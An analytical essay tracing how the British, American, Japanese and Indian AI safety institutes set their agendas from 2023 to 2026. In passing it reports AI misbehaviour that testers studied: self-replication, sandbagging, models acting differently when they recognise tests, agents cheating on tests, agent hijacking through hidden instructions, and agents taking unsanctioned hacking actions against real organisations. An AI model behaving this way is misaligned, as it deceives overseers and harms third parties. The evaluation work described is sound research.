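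RAND played down its part. According to Cruz's letter, its spokesman said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him describing RAND's job as doing research on important subjects and then sharing it. Cruz had an obvious interest in playing up RAND's role. He was attacking a Democratic administration less than two months before an election, and he described the safety part of the order as a plan to control what Americans can see and share, though little in that part concerns speech apart from some provisions on labelling and detecting AI-generated content. But his letter relies on Politico for the facts about drafting, and RAND's spokesman disputed how much RAND had contributed, not that it had contributed.

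Some RAND staff also raised concerns about the organisation's work on AI at a meeting, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter that refers to a recording of the meeting. The reporter who obtained the recording said it wasn't necessarily unusual for Matheny and Alstott to have come to RAND straight from the White House.

Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, responded to a broader criticism that its money was pulling Washington's attention away from present-day harms. He told Politico that funding work on catastrophic risks doesn't mean dismissing other research, and that people had called his organisation's pandemic work speculative before COVID. But the critics had a reasonable point about the evidence. Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics.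 Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained to Politico that a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers had found only what anyone could find with Google. In January 2024 RAND published its own experiment, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference between their plans. RAND deserves some credit for publishing a result that made its own testimony look too confident, but the result came after the order.

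### Who was doing the persuading inside the White House?

While at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who would become Biden's special adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork for Buchanan's move and reported on it in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan came on loan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding.

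Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule, and that he took orders only from Biden and senior aides. According to the newspaper, his main achievement in the White House was helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which many people wanted for reasons unrelated to human extinction. The Examiner also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, which applies the selection explanation to funders instead of ministers. Open Philanthropy may have paid for CSET because its founders already cared about AI and national security, in which case the money made their views more prominent but didn't change them.

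Matheny's career makes it hard to separate the safety community from the security establishment. He had directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research body and sat on a national commission on AI. An official with that background could easily have wanted to know whether AI would help terrorists make a virus, even without any contact with effective altruists. Matheny could represent both groups, whereas in Britain the intelligence officials on the taskforce's board were different people from the researchers it hired.

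None of these people were recruits hired to build the institute. Buchanan was an adviser to the president, and Matheny and Alstott were outside experts by 2023. If the safety community shaped the order, it did so through people it had already placed around Biden. That is closer to what think tanks and company executives may have done with Sunak than to what Hogarth's researchers did afterwards.

### Biden and the film

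Biden himself left less evidence than Sunak. On 4 May 2023, nearly three weeks before Sunak met company heads in Downing Street, Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He didn't specify the danger, and when he signed the order in October he talked at length about deepfakes, including one of himself that had made him wonder when he had said such a thing.

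The best-known story about Biden's motives comes from his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about what could go wrong with AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

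Reed's story is probably true, since he had no reason to invent it, but it can't explain the order. His wording allows that Biden may already have been worried. The film came out in July 2023, when the White House was finishing its negotiations with the seven companies and three months after Matheny had suggested the reporting requirement. A film about a machine that escapes its makers' control might have made Biden readier to accept the definition's third example, but it would not have given him the idea of a threshold for DNA models. Reed was also talking to reporters about the order's launch, and a story about the president watching a film makes a dry document more appealing.

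In the same interview, Reed said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and that voice cloning had alarmed him. This and the remarks at the signing suggest that Biden worried about AI in general and deception in particular. The order's opening fits that, since its list of possible harms begins with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation and ends with national security. But safety and security is the first of the eight principles that follow, with biotechnology and cybersecurity among the most pressing risks. Biden evidently approved the emphasis on dual-use models, but there's no good evidence that he came up with it. A president who signs such a long order relies on his staff for nearly all of the details.

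### Kelly and Christiano

Biden issued the order more than three months before the institute had staff. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser, its director. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, Kelly was a driving force behind the domestic parts of the order, where she worked on competition, privacy, and protections for workers and consumers.

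The American institute leaned away from workers and consumers, although it should have leaned towards them if directors brought their priorities with them. Kelly seems to have run the institute as the White House wanted, carrying out parts of the order that covered issues she hadn't been known for.

In April Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models for "capabilities of national security concern". Christiano had co-founded the organisation behind the self-replication tests and advised Britain's taskforce. The Daily Beast reproduced a post in which another person said he put the chance of "doom" at 50% once AI systems reach human-level intelligence. He and Matheny had also been among the first trustees of the body that oversees Anthropic. Anthropic says that Matheny stepped down in December 2023 and that Christiano did so in April 2024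 to take the government job. Cruz was therefore out of date when he described Matheny as a current trustee that September.

In March, VentureBeat cited two unnamed sources who said that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism could damage the institute's objectivity. The sources said the decision had come directly from Raimondo. Two anonymous sources aren't enough to tell whether the objectors were a handful of people or most of a department.

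If the report is right, it is strong evidence for the selection explanation. NIST's existing staff had spent years on a broader idea of AI risk that included bias, privacy and transparency. Raimondo, a cabinet secretary, brought in Christiano from the safety community against the wishes of at least some of them, after Biden had signed an order about the dangers Christiano specialised in. But she didn't hire only people like him. On the same day she appointed Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who writes about the ethics of technology, as a senior adviser.

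Congress also worried about the safety community. In late 2023, lawmakers warned NIST about its plan to work with RAND on AI safety research, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. A month later, two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million to set up the institute, arguing that the United States needed the money to keep its lead in setting safety standards, Nextgov reported. Support for a testing body therefore extended beyond people who feared extinction.

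### Did the staff go beyond their instructions?

In 2024 the institute mostly did what Biden and the White House had asked of NIST. On 26 July, 270 days after the order, it published draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidance advised developers to anticipate how someone might misuse a model, measure the risk, and have safeguards ready before release. The staff took the subject and the term "dual-use foundation model" from the order. They covered the first two of the three dangers in Biden's definition, weapons and cyber-attack, and added the use of models to make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The third danger, models evading control, largely fell outside a document about deliberate misuse, which is surprising if Christiano was steering the institute towards the danger he feared most.

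On the same day, NIST published the companion guide for generative AI that the order had also required. It lists 12 risks, including harmful bias, privacy, environmental damage and false information as well as help with weapons. NIST produced both documents to the same deadline, and its newer team wrote the narrower one. The difference in scope partly reflects the different tasks in the order, but it also gives some idea of what an institute run by NIST's existing staff might have worked on.

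The staff had more freedom with testing. In August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The order hadn't provided for this access, though the White House had promised evaluations when it announced the institute, and the British had had a similar arrangement since 2023. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. Both tests covered biology, cyber-attack, and "software and AI development", meaning how well the model could do the work of AI engineers.

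That last subject, whether a model can speed up the building of other models, is the clearest case of staff going beyond the order, because Biden's three examples don't include it. Such a model worries the safety community because it could make AI progress too fast for people to supervise. Britain's founding paper had mentioned a test of this kind in November 2023, so the Americans may have borrowed it from their partners rather than from Christiano, but either way it came from people who build tests.

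Two days after the release of the upgraded Claude, Biden signed a national security memorandum, which the White House published as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Officials presented it as the document Biden had requested in the executive order, which asked for guidance on the military and intelligence agencies' use of AI and on threats from adversaries. It was three months late and gave the institute duties that Biden hadn't asked for. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing, and required it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests had to cover cyber-attack, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the automated development of other models with such abilities.

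By then the institute had agreements with two companies and had already tested a model's skill at AI development. On that point the president was telling its staff to continue work they had started, although officials had been drafting the memorandum for months and may have discussed it with the institute. The memorandum also divided up the secret work, giving nuclear tests to the Energy Department and classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency. Its list of subjects for testing ended with any "other risks" that the institute itself identified, so a year after Biden's staff chose the main dangers in the 2023 order, they formally let the testers add to them.

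## What changed when politicians turned to security in 2025?

Voters replaced both governments that had founded the institutes in 2023. Keir Starmer's Labour Party took office in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. By June 2025, both governments had removed the word "safety" from their institute's name. The tests should have changed too if leaders set the priorities, and the staff should have continued much the same work if recruits did.

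Britain provides better evidence because most of the senior recruits stayed. Ian Hogarth remained chair, Geoffrey Irving chief scientist and Jade Leung technology chief. In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly, the director under Biden, left early in 2025. A change in the American tests could therefore have come from new leaders or from the loss of the people who had been running the tests.

### What Kyle announced in Munich

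Peter Kyle, Starmer's science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He talked about state-backed hackers who use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, and criminals who used a live deepfake on a video call to steal $25 million.

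Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he mentioned this straight after weapons and cyber-attacks. The first few minutes of his speech might have suggested that he would end this work. Near the end he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be "avoided at all costs". He took this warning from the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and the institute coordinated, so this part of the speech is weak evidence of what Kyle would have thought without the institute.

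Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He repeated his statement in Munich that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers. This is the clearest public example of a British minister telling the institute what to test. In Munich he had made the statement just after mentioning DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had surprised the industry, and he said Britain had to examine models from every country.

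The instruction may not have changed the staff's work much. In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had written that it regularly tested publicly available models to get a snapshot of the frontier, so it might have tested DeepSeek's models without being told to. But "publicly available" can also describe models that people can use only through a company's website, so Kyle may have been asking for more work on downloadable models than the staff had been doing.

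The criminal misuse team he announced was a clearer addition. It would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on fraud and on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute's 2024 test suites did not cover these crimes, and the government had announced plans that same month to ban AI tools optimised for making such images. Ministers appear to have given the institute a subject they already cared about.

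### "The work won't change"

In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that went with the speech, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Officials wrote there that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and Hogarth said it had focused on security "from the start". These statements can all be true only if the institute had never done much work on bias.

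The institute's stated remit included bias, which Sunak had promised it would study and DSIT had put in the founding paper. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* in Fortune, noted that the institute had also invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces social biases in transport and emergency services. In February 2024 Hogarth had announced the hiring of Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead work on societal impacts. In September 2023 Hogarth had told the Lords that security came "up front" and that other work would develop in parallel. By 2025 this was being described as a focus on security from the start.

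Hogarth was closer to the truth about the tests. The UK AI Safety Institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not social harms. The staff had hardly used the permission that Kyle later withdrew. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* gives part of the reason. It says the early scope was limited to areas where the risks were significant and plausible, and where the institute had built up its own expertise or found partners who had it. Its choice of tests therefore depended partly on whom it had hired.

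The withdrawal still mattered to outsiders such as Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the bodies whose research the government's institute was meant to build on. He was "deeply concerned" and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with these harms, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle answered in his letter that his department was already dealing with bias through a grant competition and its work on checking AI systems. Officials had made a similar argument before the Bletchley summit, when they left bias to other bodies to avoid duplication.

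Meyer suspected that the minister ruled out work the institute was barely doing because Britain was falling into line with Trump. That week, both countries had refused to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance said he hadn't come "to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity. The reference to freedom of speech supports Meyer's suspicion, because the British institute had no known programme on it, while American Republicans had raised it as a complaint about AI policy. Their 2024 platform promised AI development "rooted in free speech", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

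But Kyle renamed his institute more than three months before the Americans renamed theirs, and he talked about losing control of AI in ways Vance probably would not have. Perhaps the British government wanted to keep the institute welcome in Washington without changing much of what it did. Kyle gave a more ordinary reason, that the public would expect such an institute to work on security.

Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI that escapes control, which turned out to be wrong. The mistake is understandable because the article first appeared the evening before the speech, and the press release doesn't mention loss of control. A reader of the release alone would have thought that Kyle had kept the work on weapons and dropped the rest.

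### What the British staff did next

In the three months after Munich, the UK AI Security Institute set out its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control" (11 March), announced 20 winners of its Systemic Safety Grants (3 April), and published a research agenda (6 May). The grants kept "Safety" in their name, although Kyle had just removed the word from the institute's.

The best record of the later agenda is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests on more than 30 models. It describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research" and covers cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. The 2024 test suites covered the same subjects, although staff then treated loss of control as part of autonomy.

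For loss of control, the staff tested abilities that a model would need to escape human oversight. One was self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. The best models' success rate on simplified versions of this task rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Another was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Some models could do this when asked, but the staff had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting either behavior. The self-replication trend suggests that the staff kept working on the same question through a change of government and a change of name, although they may have tested some of the older models later.

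The institute also kept studying AI's effects on society. The staff reported that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people were increasingly trusting AI agents with tasks such as moving assets. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also reported a study of persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, the institute's first paper in *Science*. In May 2026 The Star still listed the manipulation of human behaviour among the institute's main subjects. Summerfield and Irving are both listed as contributors to the Trends Report.

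Persuasion is easy to defend as a security subject, since a hostile state might use it to interfere in an election. Emotional support is much harder to justify on those grounds, and a minister who wanted the institute to study only weapons and crime would have had good reason to object. But Kyle had ruled out only bias and freedom of speech. Bias isn't among the report's six subjects, so the staff seem to have followed his instruction as written and continued their other work. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute was calling part of its work "societal resilience research", which sounds more like security than "societal impacts", but the December report used the older phrase again.

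Beaumont, the new director from GCHQ, was the person most likely to narrow the agenda. He arrived in late 2025, too late to have had a part in the renaming. He praised the institute's "clearer, more focused remit", but the achievements he listed included a new benchmark for early signs of self-replication, ways to detect sandbagging, and a partnership with Google DeepMind covering AI's effects on users' emotions and on the economy. In May 2026 he told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Star, that AI's mimicry of human behaviour was a major fear. His staff were also studying whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them.

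All of this is what we would expect if the recruits set the working agenda, but it would be stronger evidence if Kyle had wanted something else. He had told an international audience that losing control of AI had to be avoided at all costs, so his scientists were doing what he wanted when they kept studying the problem. Only a minister telling them to stop could have shown who was in charge, and no British minister has done that.

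### America drops "safety"

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His party had promised in its platform to repeal the order, calling it "dangerous" and accusing Biden of imposing "radical left-wing ideas". The revocation didn't close the institute, because the order hadn't created it and its access to unreleased models came from voluntary agreements.

The institute kept its name for another four months, until Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute had only ever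 published voluntary guidance and couldn't stop a company from releasing anything.

Lutnick's department gave CAISI six tasks:

- write guidelines for securing AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for national-security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
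- assess American and adversaries' AI systems, and track how widely people adopt foreign ones;
- look for security flaws, foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on testing;
- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

The word "demonstrable" covers weapons and hacking, which testers can measure today, but seems to leave out models that evade their makers' control, a danger Biden's staff had included in the 2023 order. The list includes covert behaviour only in adversaries' models. CAISI's staff therefore had a clear mandate to find out whether a Chinese model was hiding something from its users, but no equally clear mandate to check American models.

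People interpreted the change quite differently. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece for Harvard Kennedy School that it was a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed CAISI's focus on vulnerabilities and risks in both domestic and foreign models. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would put more emphasis on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating its safety. Carvao and Carson may both be right, since Carvao was describing the purpose the administration gave the institute and Carson was describing what it would test.

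### What the American testers worked on

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommendations, over 25 of which named NIST. By December CAISI was recruiting experts to "help us deliver on" the plan. Hogarth had left most of the detail open when he appealed in 2023 for people to spend £100 million on AI safety, whereas CAISI's recruits would be joining a programme that the White House had already written.

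The most detailed account of CAISI's work is in slides that NIST (2026) presented in March 2026. CAISI listed five areas of focus, none of which is about finding out whether a model is dangerous: spreading AI through the American economy, getting other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

The tests were more familiar. CAISI still assessed models for dangerous abilities in cyber, chemistry and biology, alongside a group of agencies that it chaired. It still had agreements that let staff examine models before release and try to break their safeguards. Under Trump, its partners for sharing tests and data included METR, formerly ARC Evals, whose self-replication tests Britain's taskforce had adopted. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was another partner, as was the RAND Corporation, which Senator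 Ted Cruz had accused eighteen months earlier of helping to write a plan to control what Americans can see and share.

CAISI's access to companies also widened. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had expanded its work with both institutes to cover newer products, including AI agents. By the summer of 2026, CAISI was working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

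The work on autonomy changed more. In 2024 the institute tested how well models could do AI development, alongside tests of biology and cyber-attack. In the 2026 slides, CAISI listed software engineering under general capabilities, with mathematics and reasoning, and listed only cyber, chemical and biological tests under national security. The staff may have been running similar coding tasks, but they no longer presented a high score as a warning.

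Some work on misbehaving models continued under other headings. CAISI published research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores, a problem that safety researchers have worried about for years, and filed it under securing agents. Under Biden, the staff had also built a test of agent hijacking, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. They published their first hijacking experiments in January 2025. Under Trump, as the United States competed with China, they used an automated version of the test to compare American and Chinese models, and reported that the Chinese ones were much easier to hijack.

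Politicians were most directly responsible for the evaluations of Chinese models. In the Action Plan, the White House asked for published assessments of whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers. CAISI later reported that DeepSeek's models advance the party's narratives. That finding concerns political bias, which the minister responsible for CAISI had recently complained about in the form of censorship, and has little to do with catastrophic risk. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after its release in June. In July it tested the cyber abilities of a third, Kimi K3, with the British institute, which had been told to look at models from any country, as CAISI (2026) reported.

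The administration's attack on social themes mostly hit parts of NIST outside the institute, because NIST's longer-standing staff had done that work. In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to managing AI risk. In March 2026 NIST still described the revision as forthcoming. That May it removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 organisations that had advised the institute, and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the consortium's six new task groups works on chemical and biological security, and another on "bias and limitations" of generative tools. Bias, which Kyle had excluded by name in London, therefore remained a subject of work in Washington,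 though perhaps with a different meaning.

### Who runs the American institute?

Trump's officials have had trouble keeping a director. After firing one within days in April 2026, they appointed Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Financial Express reported that he resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who leads the parent institute, took over as acting director. Neither Fall nor Raman has an obvious link to the safety community.

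The White House has meanwhile become more involved with the institute. On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House (in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would have been around the time of the failed appointment. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

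Closer control may already have affected what the public sees. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry, while others thought the attention might bring more money. The institute hadn't stopped publishing altogether. The same month, NIST announced its advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models, though such advice is less awkward for a company than a report on its product.

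### "Super intelligence"

The institute changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact day is unclear. Trump ordered agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence" in September, and NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. Reuters was using the institute's new name by 12 October.

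The order covered the whole government and was not specific to the institute's work. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the department told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a description of the institute that was online in late November, repeats Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word as the institute's remit, including the "demonstrable risks", with "SI" in place of "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, and many of them consider it the greatest danger. Although the institute has the word in its name, it has no written instruction to study whether people could control such a system.

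### Old work under a new label?

Comparing the working agendas by subject makes it easier to tell which parts moved.

| Subject | Britain, 2024 | Britain, 2025–26 | United States, 2024 | United States, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attack | Core tests | Core tests | Core tests | Core tests |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Tests of autonomous agents | Self-replication, sandbagging, human oversight | Skill at AI development | Software skill as a general ability; cheating on tests |
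| Persuasion and social effects | Early research, grants | Persuasion, emotional support | Little | Chinese models' political slant |
| Bias and discrimination | In the remit, little testing | Excluded | Mostly elsewhere in NIST | A consortium group |
| Foreign models | Publicly available models | Models from any country, on the minister's instruction | Little | Repeated tests of Chinese models |
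| Ordinary crime | Little | A dedicated team | Draft guidance on sexual images | Not a stated task |

Politicians changed the institutes' names, ruled out some subjects and added others, usually ones with an obvious public or diplomatic use. They did not stop the tests for weapons and cyber-attack in either country. The tests survived in America even though Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and most of the people around the institute changed. If the tests had depended on a few recruits from the safety community, they should have been among the first things to go. Intelligence agencies also wanted them, and apparently so did the companies that kept signing agreements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presented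 the company's testing agreements with both institutes as a way to manage risks to national security and build public trust.

Work on loss of control flourished in Britain, where the recruits who cared about it stayed and the minister agreed with them. It shrank in America, where Lutnick's list left it out and the institute lost staff. To separate these two causes, we would need to know how many of the people who designed the 2024 tests were still at CAISI a year later. If most had stayed, Lutnick's list probably changed what they did, but if most had gone, the work may have shrunk because they left.

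In Britain, staff kept doing more or less the same work under the new "security" name. Kyle, the minister, knew about the loss-of-control research and described it himself in the speech that introduced the name. Nobody has said publicly who thought of the name. It could have come from the institute as easily as from Kyle's office, because Hogarth, the institute's chair, had called his priorities "national security risks" since 2023. The name would have appealed both to a minister who wanted to sound unlike the doomsayers and to a chair who wanted to protect his researchers.

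Staff in America had less room to choose their own work. CAISI matched nearly every project in its slides to a line of the Action Plan, including the hijacking research that its staff had begun before the plan existed. Civil servants do this under every government, and it probably helped some older projects to survive. But "demonstrable risks" covers less than "security", and staff would have struggled to fit a study of AI models escaping human control under the narrower phrase while nobody could point to a case.

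By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In August the British institute disclosed that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it described "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The American institute's November advice covers incidents that happen while a company is still training or testing a model, before criminals or foreign governments could misuse it. The White House's Action Plan had asked for work on AI incidents, as Raunak and Cihon told an audience that May in *AI Incident Management* (2026), but mainly to protect critical services when systems fail. The summer's events probably explain why the staff turned to training and testing, and they let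 CAISI return to a subject that neither its leaders nor its new directors had asked for.

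## Do institutes with other leaders and other recruits have other priorities?

In America new leaders arrived at about the time the old staff left, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. Other countries offer a different comparison. Japan, France and India set up institutes between February 2024 and January 2025, and relied mainly on civil servants, state laboratories and universities to run them. None of the people in charge has an obvious link to the safety community. (Canada would be a muddier case, because Yoshua Bengio, who advised Britain's taskforce, founded his research institute in Montreal.)

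If recruits from the safety community made catastrophic risk a priority at the British and American institutes, these three institutes should put less effort into it. They do seem to, although the gap is smaller for France's. But the three countries' ministers also talked about catastrophe less than Sunak did, so the same pattern would appear if leaders had set the priorities.

| | Founding and parent body | Who ran it | Reason given at the start | Listed priorities |
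|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023; science department | Ian Hogarth, an investor, as chair; Oliver Ilott, from Sunak's private office, as director | To "minimise surprise" from advances in AI | Dual-use abilities, societal impacts, system security, loss of control |
| United States | November 2023; NIST, in the Commerce Department | Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser | To write guidelines and test for "dangerous capabilities" | Misuse of dual-use models; tests of biology, cyber-attack and AI development |
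| Japan | February 2024; Information-technology Promotion Agency | Akiko Murakami, from IBM Japan and an insurer | Growing international interest in AI safety | Standards and methods for evaluating AI; work with institutes abroad |
| France | January 2025; no legal body of its own | The national security secretariat and the economy ministry's business directorate, jointly | Trust, so that people will use AI | Systemic risks to national security; support for regulators; performance and reliability |
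| India | Announced January 2025; IndiaAI Mission | Abhishek Singh, a ministry official, heads the parent mission | To help researchers and developers build safety tools | Bias, privacy and auditing; later also deepfakes and security testing |

Singapore's institute may belong with Japan's. It concentrates on content assurance and safe model design, according to Vision IAS's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), a digest for exam candidates. This evidence is a single second-hand line, so it deserves little weight.

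### Japan and its twelve ministries

In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), Japan's economy ministry (METI) explained the new institute as a response to growing international interest in AI safety. It gave the institute three provisional tasks: to study standards for evaluating AI safety, to examine evaluation methods, and to work with similar institutes such as the British and American ones. The ministry didn't name any specific danger, so the list doesn't show whether it thought AI was more likely to help spread a virus or misinformation.

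The managers came from information technology and the civil service. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024), Murakami joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in 1999 and the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021, where she was still chief data officer while running the institute. Of her two deputies, Kenji Hiramoto had worked for the technology company NTT DATA and then on the government's data strategy, and Hideyuki Teraoka had started out in the old posts ministry. People with these careers would probably think of safety first in terms of standards and good data, though the careers of three managers are weak evidence of whom they hired.

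Japan's organisation chart also separates the institute's remit from its agenda. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policies, while a steering committee under the institute's director assesses policies for individual projects (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). On paper, then, Murakami had something like Hogarth's freedom to choose the work. Hogarth had named cyber and biological threats within three months of starting. Ten months after the Japanese institute opened, Hiramoto (2024), in *AI safety initiative in Japan*, set the institute's work within a government strategy whose safety aims were governance and rules, AI safety, preventing false information, and intellectual property. "AI safety" could include bioweapons, but they were not listed as a separate aim.

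Security officials were involved in Japan's institute from the start. In February 2024, METI named the defence ministry and the police agency among nine relevant ministries and agencies. By July 2025 there were twelve, with the addition of the ministries for health, agriculture, and land and transport. These oversee hospitals, farms and railways, so the institute seems to have been moving towards everyday uses of AI. Japan's experience suggests that involving security officials isn't enough to make weapons the priority, at least when they are a small minority.

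### India's agenda came before its institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced India's AI safety institute on 30 January 2025 and said it would take a "techno-legal approach", roughly legal rules backed by technical tools. His ministry said the institute would help researchers and developers build tools and processes for AI safety (Press Information Bureau, 2025). He spoke at an event about industrial policy, where the main news was that more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, had become available through the IndiaAI Mission, the programme that would also house the institute (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025).

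Vaishnaw's ministry presented eight existing projects on privacy and algorithm auditing as the core of its safety work. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, concerned machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The government had settled the themes before Vaishnaw announced the institute. According to the Press Information Bureau, they included bias mitigation, privacy tools, explainable AI and ethical certification, and the mission was already taking bids for a second round, due by 9 February 2025.

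The institute's staff can't have chosen those first themes, because the institute didn't exist yet. So the claim that recruits set them fails its hoop test, unless "recruits" includes the mission's own officials. It is less clear whether the themes came from Vaishnaw or from officials such as Singh.

The second round had a similar slant. More than 400 groups of researchers, start-ups and others sent in proposals, and a committee chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The winners included deepfake detectors, one of them from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, and projects on bias audits and on testing AI systems for security weaknesses. The applicants had some influence because they decided what to propose, but the ministry had already chosen the themes. Hogarth filtered his recruits in much the same way when he counted their years of experience in frontier AI.

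India's ministry also had a reason, unrelated to frontier models, to care about deepfakes. Its 2021 rules require social media platforms to remove deepfakes and false information promptly. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described those rules and the institute together.

Britain might have created an institute more like India's if Sunak had not moved the taskforce's money to safety research in June 2023, because the ministers' April plan also covered national capability and public trust.

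### French security officials and the weapons question

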